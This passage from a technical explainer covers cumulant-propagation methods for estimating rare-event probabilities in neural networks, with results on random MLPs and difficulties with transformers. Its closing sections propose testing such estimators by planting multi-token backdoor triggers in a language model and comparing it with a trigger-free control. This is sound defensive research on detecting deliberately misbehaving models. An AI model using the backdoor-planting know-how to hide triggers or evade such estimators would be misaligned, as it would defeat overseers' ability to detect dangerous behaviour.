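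The proposed method starts from the known input distribution and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer from the one before. The simplest version uses a Gaussian at every layer. A linear layer with weights W turns mean μ and covariance Σ into Wμ and WΣWᵀ exactly. A nonlinearity makes the distribution non-Gaussian, so the method computes the new mean and covariance and approximates the distribution by a Gaussian with those values. For ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero, a neuron's new mean is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation before the ReLU, and Φ and φ are the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function and density.

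Cumulants extend this beyond the Gaussian. The first cumulants of a random vector are its means and the second are its covariances. The third and higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how a distribution differs from one. A linear layer also transforms these exactly, applying W once to each index.

An example shows how much the third cumulant can matter. Take 256 neurons, each the ReLU of its own independent standard Gaussian, and add their values. The sum has skewness γ = 0.10, which would be hard to see in a histogram. The first correction for skewness gives the probability of lying more than x standard deviations above the mean as

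Φ(−x) + (γ/6)(x² − 1)φ(x).

| Method, for x = 5 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Mean and variance only | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| With the third cumulant | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| True value | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The Gaussian estimate is 5.4 times too low, and correcting for the third cumulant reduces the error to a factor of 1.7. But if the skewness were −0.10, the corrected formula would give a negative probability.

### Results on random networks

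Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, turned this idea into an algorithm for networks without attention. (Wilson Wu is not the Wu who built the benchmark, but Hilton worked on both papers.) The networks have random, untrained weights and standard Gaussian inputs. Given the weights of one such network, the algorithm estimates its average output over all inputs without running the network on any of them.

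The algorithm works because the neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated. With n neurons per layer, a typical covariance between two of them is about 1/√n, so the terms the algorithm leaves out shrink as the network gets wider. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/n^K. The variance of a single neuron doesn't shrink this way, and the algorithm handles such terms separately. When Wu and colleagues removed that step, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

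The rare-event test replaced the last nonlinearity with a function that is 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, and the method tracked cumulants up to order 3. This took about as much compute as 5,695 ordinary samples. With that much compute, plain sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The cumulant method had a relative error below 30% at probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶, about a hundred times lower, and it beat every alternative tested down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

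That is far more accurate than any activation-based estimator on the language-model benchmark, although the problem is much easier. The method also depends on the network being shallow. For ordinary averages at width 256, its best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient when it had four. With eight layers, they were less efficient than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to order 4.

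### What changes in a trained transformer

The benchmark's inputs aren't Gaussian, but this is less of a problem because the token probabilities at each position are known, so one can compute the exact mean, covariance and third cumulants of the embeddings. With real prompts, one would have only samples, and Wu and colleagues list such inputs as an open problem.

Attention is harder because it multiplies activations from different positions, so the cumulants have to describe all positions jointly. An input of 34 tokens has 17,408 activations in the middle of the network, and these have about 880 billion distinct third cumulants. The final event also changes from one output exceeding a threshold to one token scoring higher than 48,261 others.

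Training is the most serious difference. In the example with 256 neurons, all the weights were equal. If the weights were independent and Gaussian, positive and negative contributions would mostly cancel, and the skewness would typically be about four times smaller. Training can align the weights so that these contributions don't cancel. Wu and colleagues say that their method has good guarantees only for untrained networks, and suggest splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part.

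Low-order cumulants can fail badly on the earlier trigger, two tokens that each appear with probability 1/1,000. Let A be 1 if the first token is in its place and 0 otherwise, let B be the same for the second, and suppose a neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 1). The neuron is active only when both tokens are present, which has probability 10⁻⁶. But A + B − 1 has mean −0.998 and standard deviation 0.045, so a Gaussian fitted to it activates the neuron only when it is more than 22 standard deviations above its mean. This gives an estimated probability of 10⁻¹¹⁰, and correcting for skewness raises it only to about 10⁻¹⁰⁵.

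A method that kept A and B as independent on-off variables would get exactly 10⁻⁶, even if the trigger never appeared in the sample. So the weights contain the information that a sample of activations usually lacks. But the method has to represent that information in a suitable form, and nobody knows how to find that form for a whole language model.

The Alignment Research Center raises two deeper objections to its own proposal. First, working layer by layer loses track of where information came from. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function again and compares the two answers. The answers always agree, but a method that treats each one as a separate coin flip predicts that they agree only half the time.

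The other objection concerns activations that no input can produce. If the approximate distribution includes them, a network that checks its own consistency will appear to fail checks that it always passes on real inputs. If the distribution excludes them, the estimate is exact for some distribution of real inputs, so it can be positive only if one of those inputs fails, which brings back the problem of finding a failing input. The Center tentatively proposes tracking only summary quantities such as moments, without requiring that any actual distribution has them.

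### Tests that could expose a poor fit

The earlier check against tokens that are rare but still countable works for either route. Ten million new inputs, about 150 times the benchmark's budget, are enough to measure a probability of 10⁻⁵ to within 10%. It is better to choose the tokens by predicted probability than by observed frequency, because this also includes tokens that the model never outputs. If the fit gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the model doesn't output it for any of the ten million inputs, the fit is wrong for that token.

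When a target is too rare to estimate its probability by counting, we can still test the fit in the direction that matters, the direction α of the target's design point. We find the values that α·u exceeds on one new input in 1,000, in 10,000 and in 100,000, and compare these frequencies with the fitted distribution's probabilities of exceeding the same values. This is much more informative than a Fréchet distance, which averages over all directions and mostly reflects typical activations.

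The test should cover several levels of rarity because errors can grow farther into the tail. For example, the earlier Gaussian that was 1.29 times too wide overestimates a probability of 10⁻³ by a factor of about 8. If someone checked only that level and divided every estimate by 8, the results would still be six times too high at 10⁻⁵ and about 200 times too high at 10⁻⁹. Checking at both 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ would reveal this trend, but not a trigger that first appears at 10⁻⁶.

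Planted triggers can test that case. One picks tokens that each have probability 1/1,000 at their positions and trains the model to output the target when all of them are present. Two tokens give a trigger with probability 10⁻⁶, three give 10⁻⁹ and four give 10⁻¹². One then inserts the trigger into 10,000 otherwise random inputs and counts how often the target appears. If a three-token trigger works 90% of the time, the target's true probability is at least 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, because other inputs that produce it can only add to this. This method gives a lower bound without billions of model runs, even for probabilities too small for any brute-force benchmark to measure.

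A second model, trained in the same way but without the trigger, would serve as a control. The Alignment Research Center argues that an inaccurate estimate can still be useful, as long as it is clearly higher for a model that sometimes misbehaves deliberately than for a harmless one. Comparing the estimates for the two models would show whether an estimator meets this standard. One could also vary the trigger, so that in some models each token raises the target's logit a little by itself and in others the logit rises only when all the tokens are present. Estimators that extrapolate from samples should do much better on the first kind. A planted trigger may leave traces in the weights or activations that a naturally learned one doesn't, so failing this test would be stronger evidence about an estimator than passing it.
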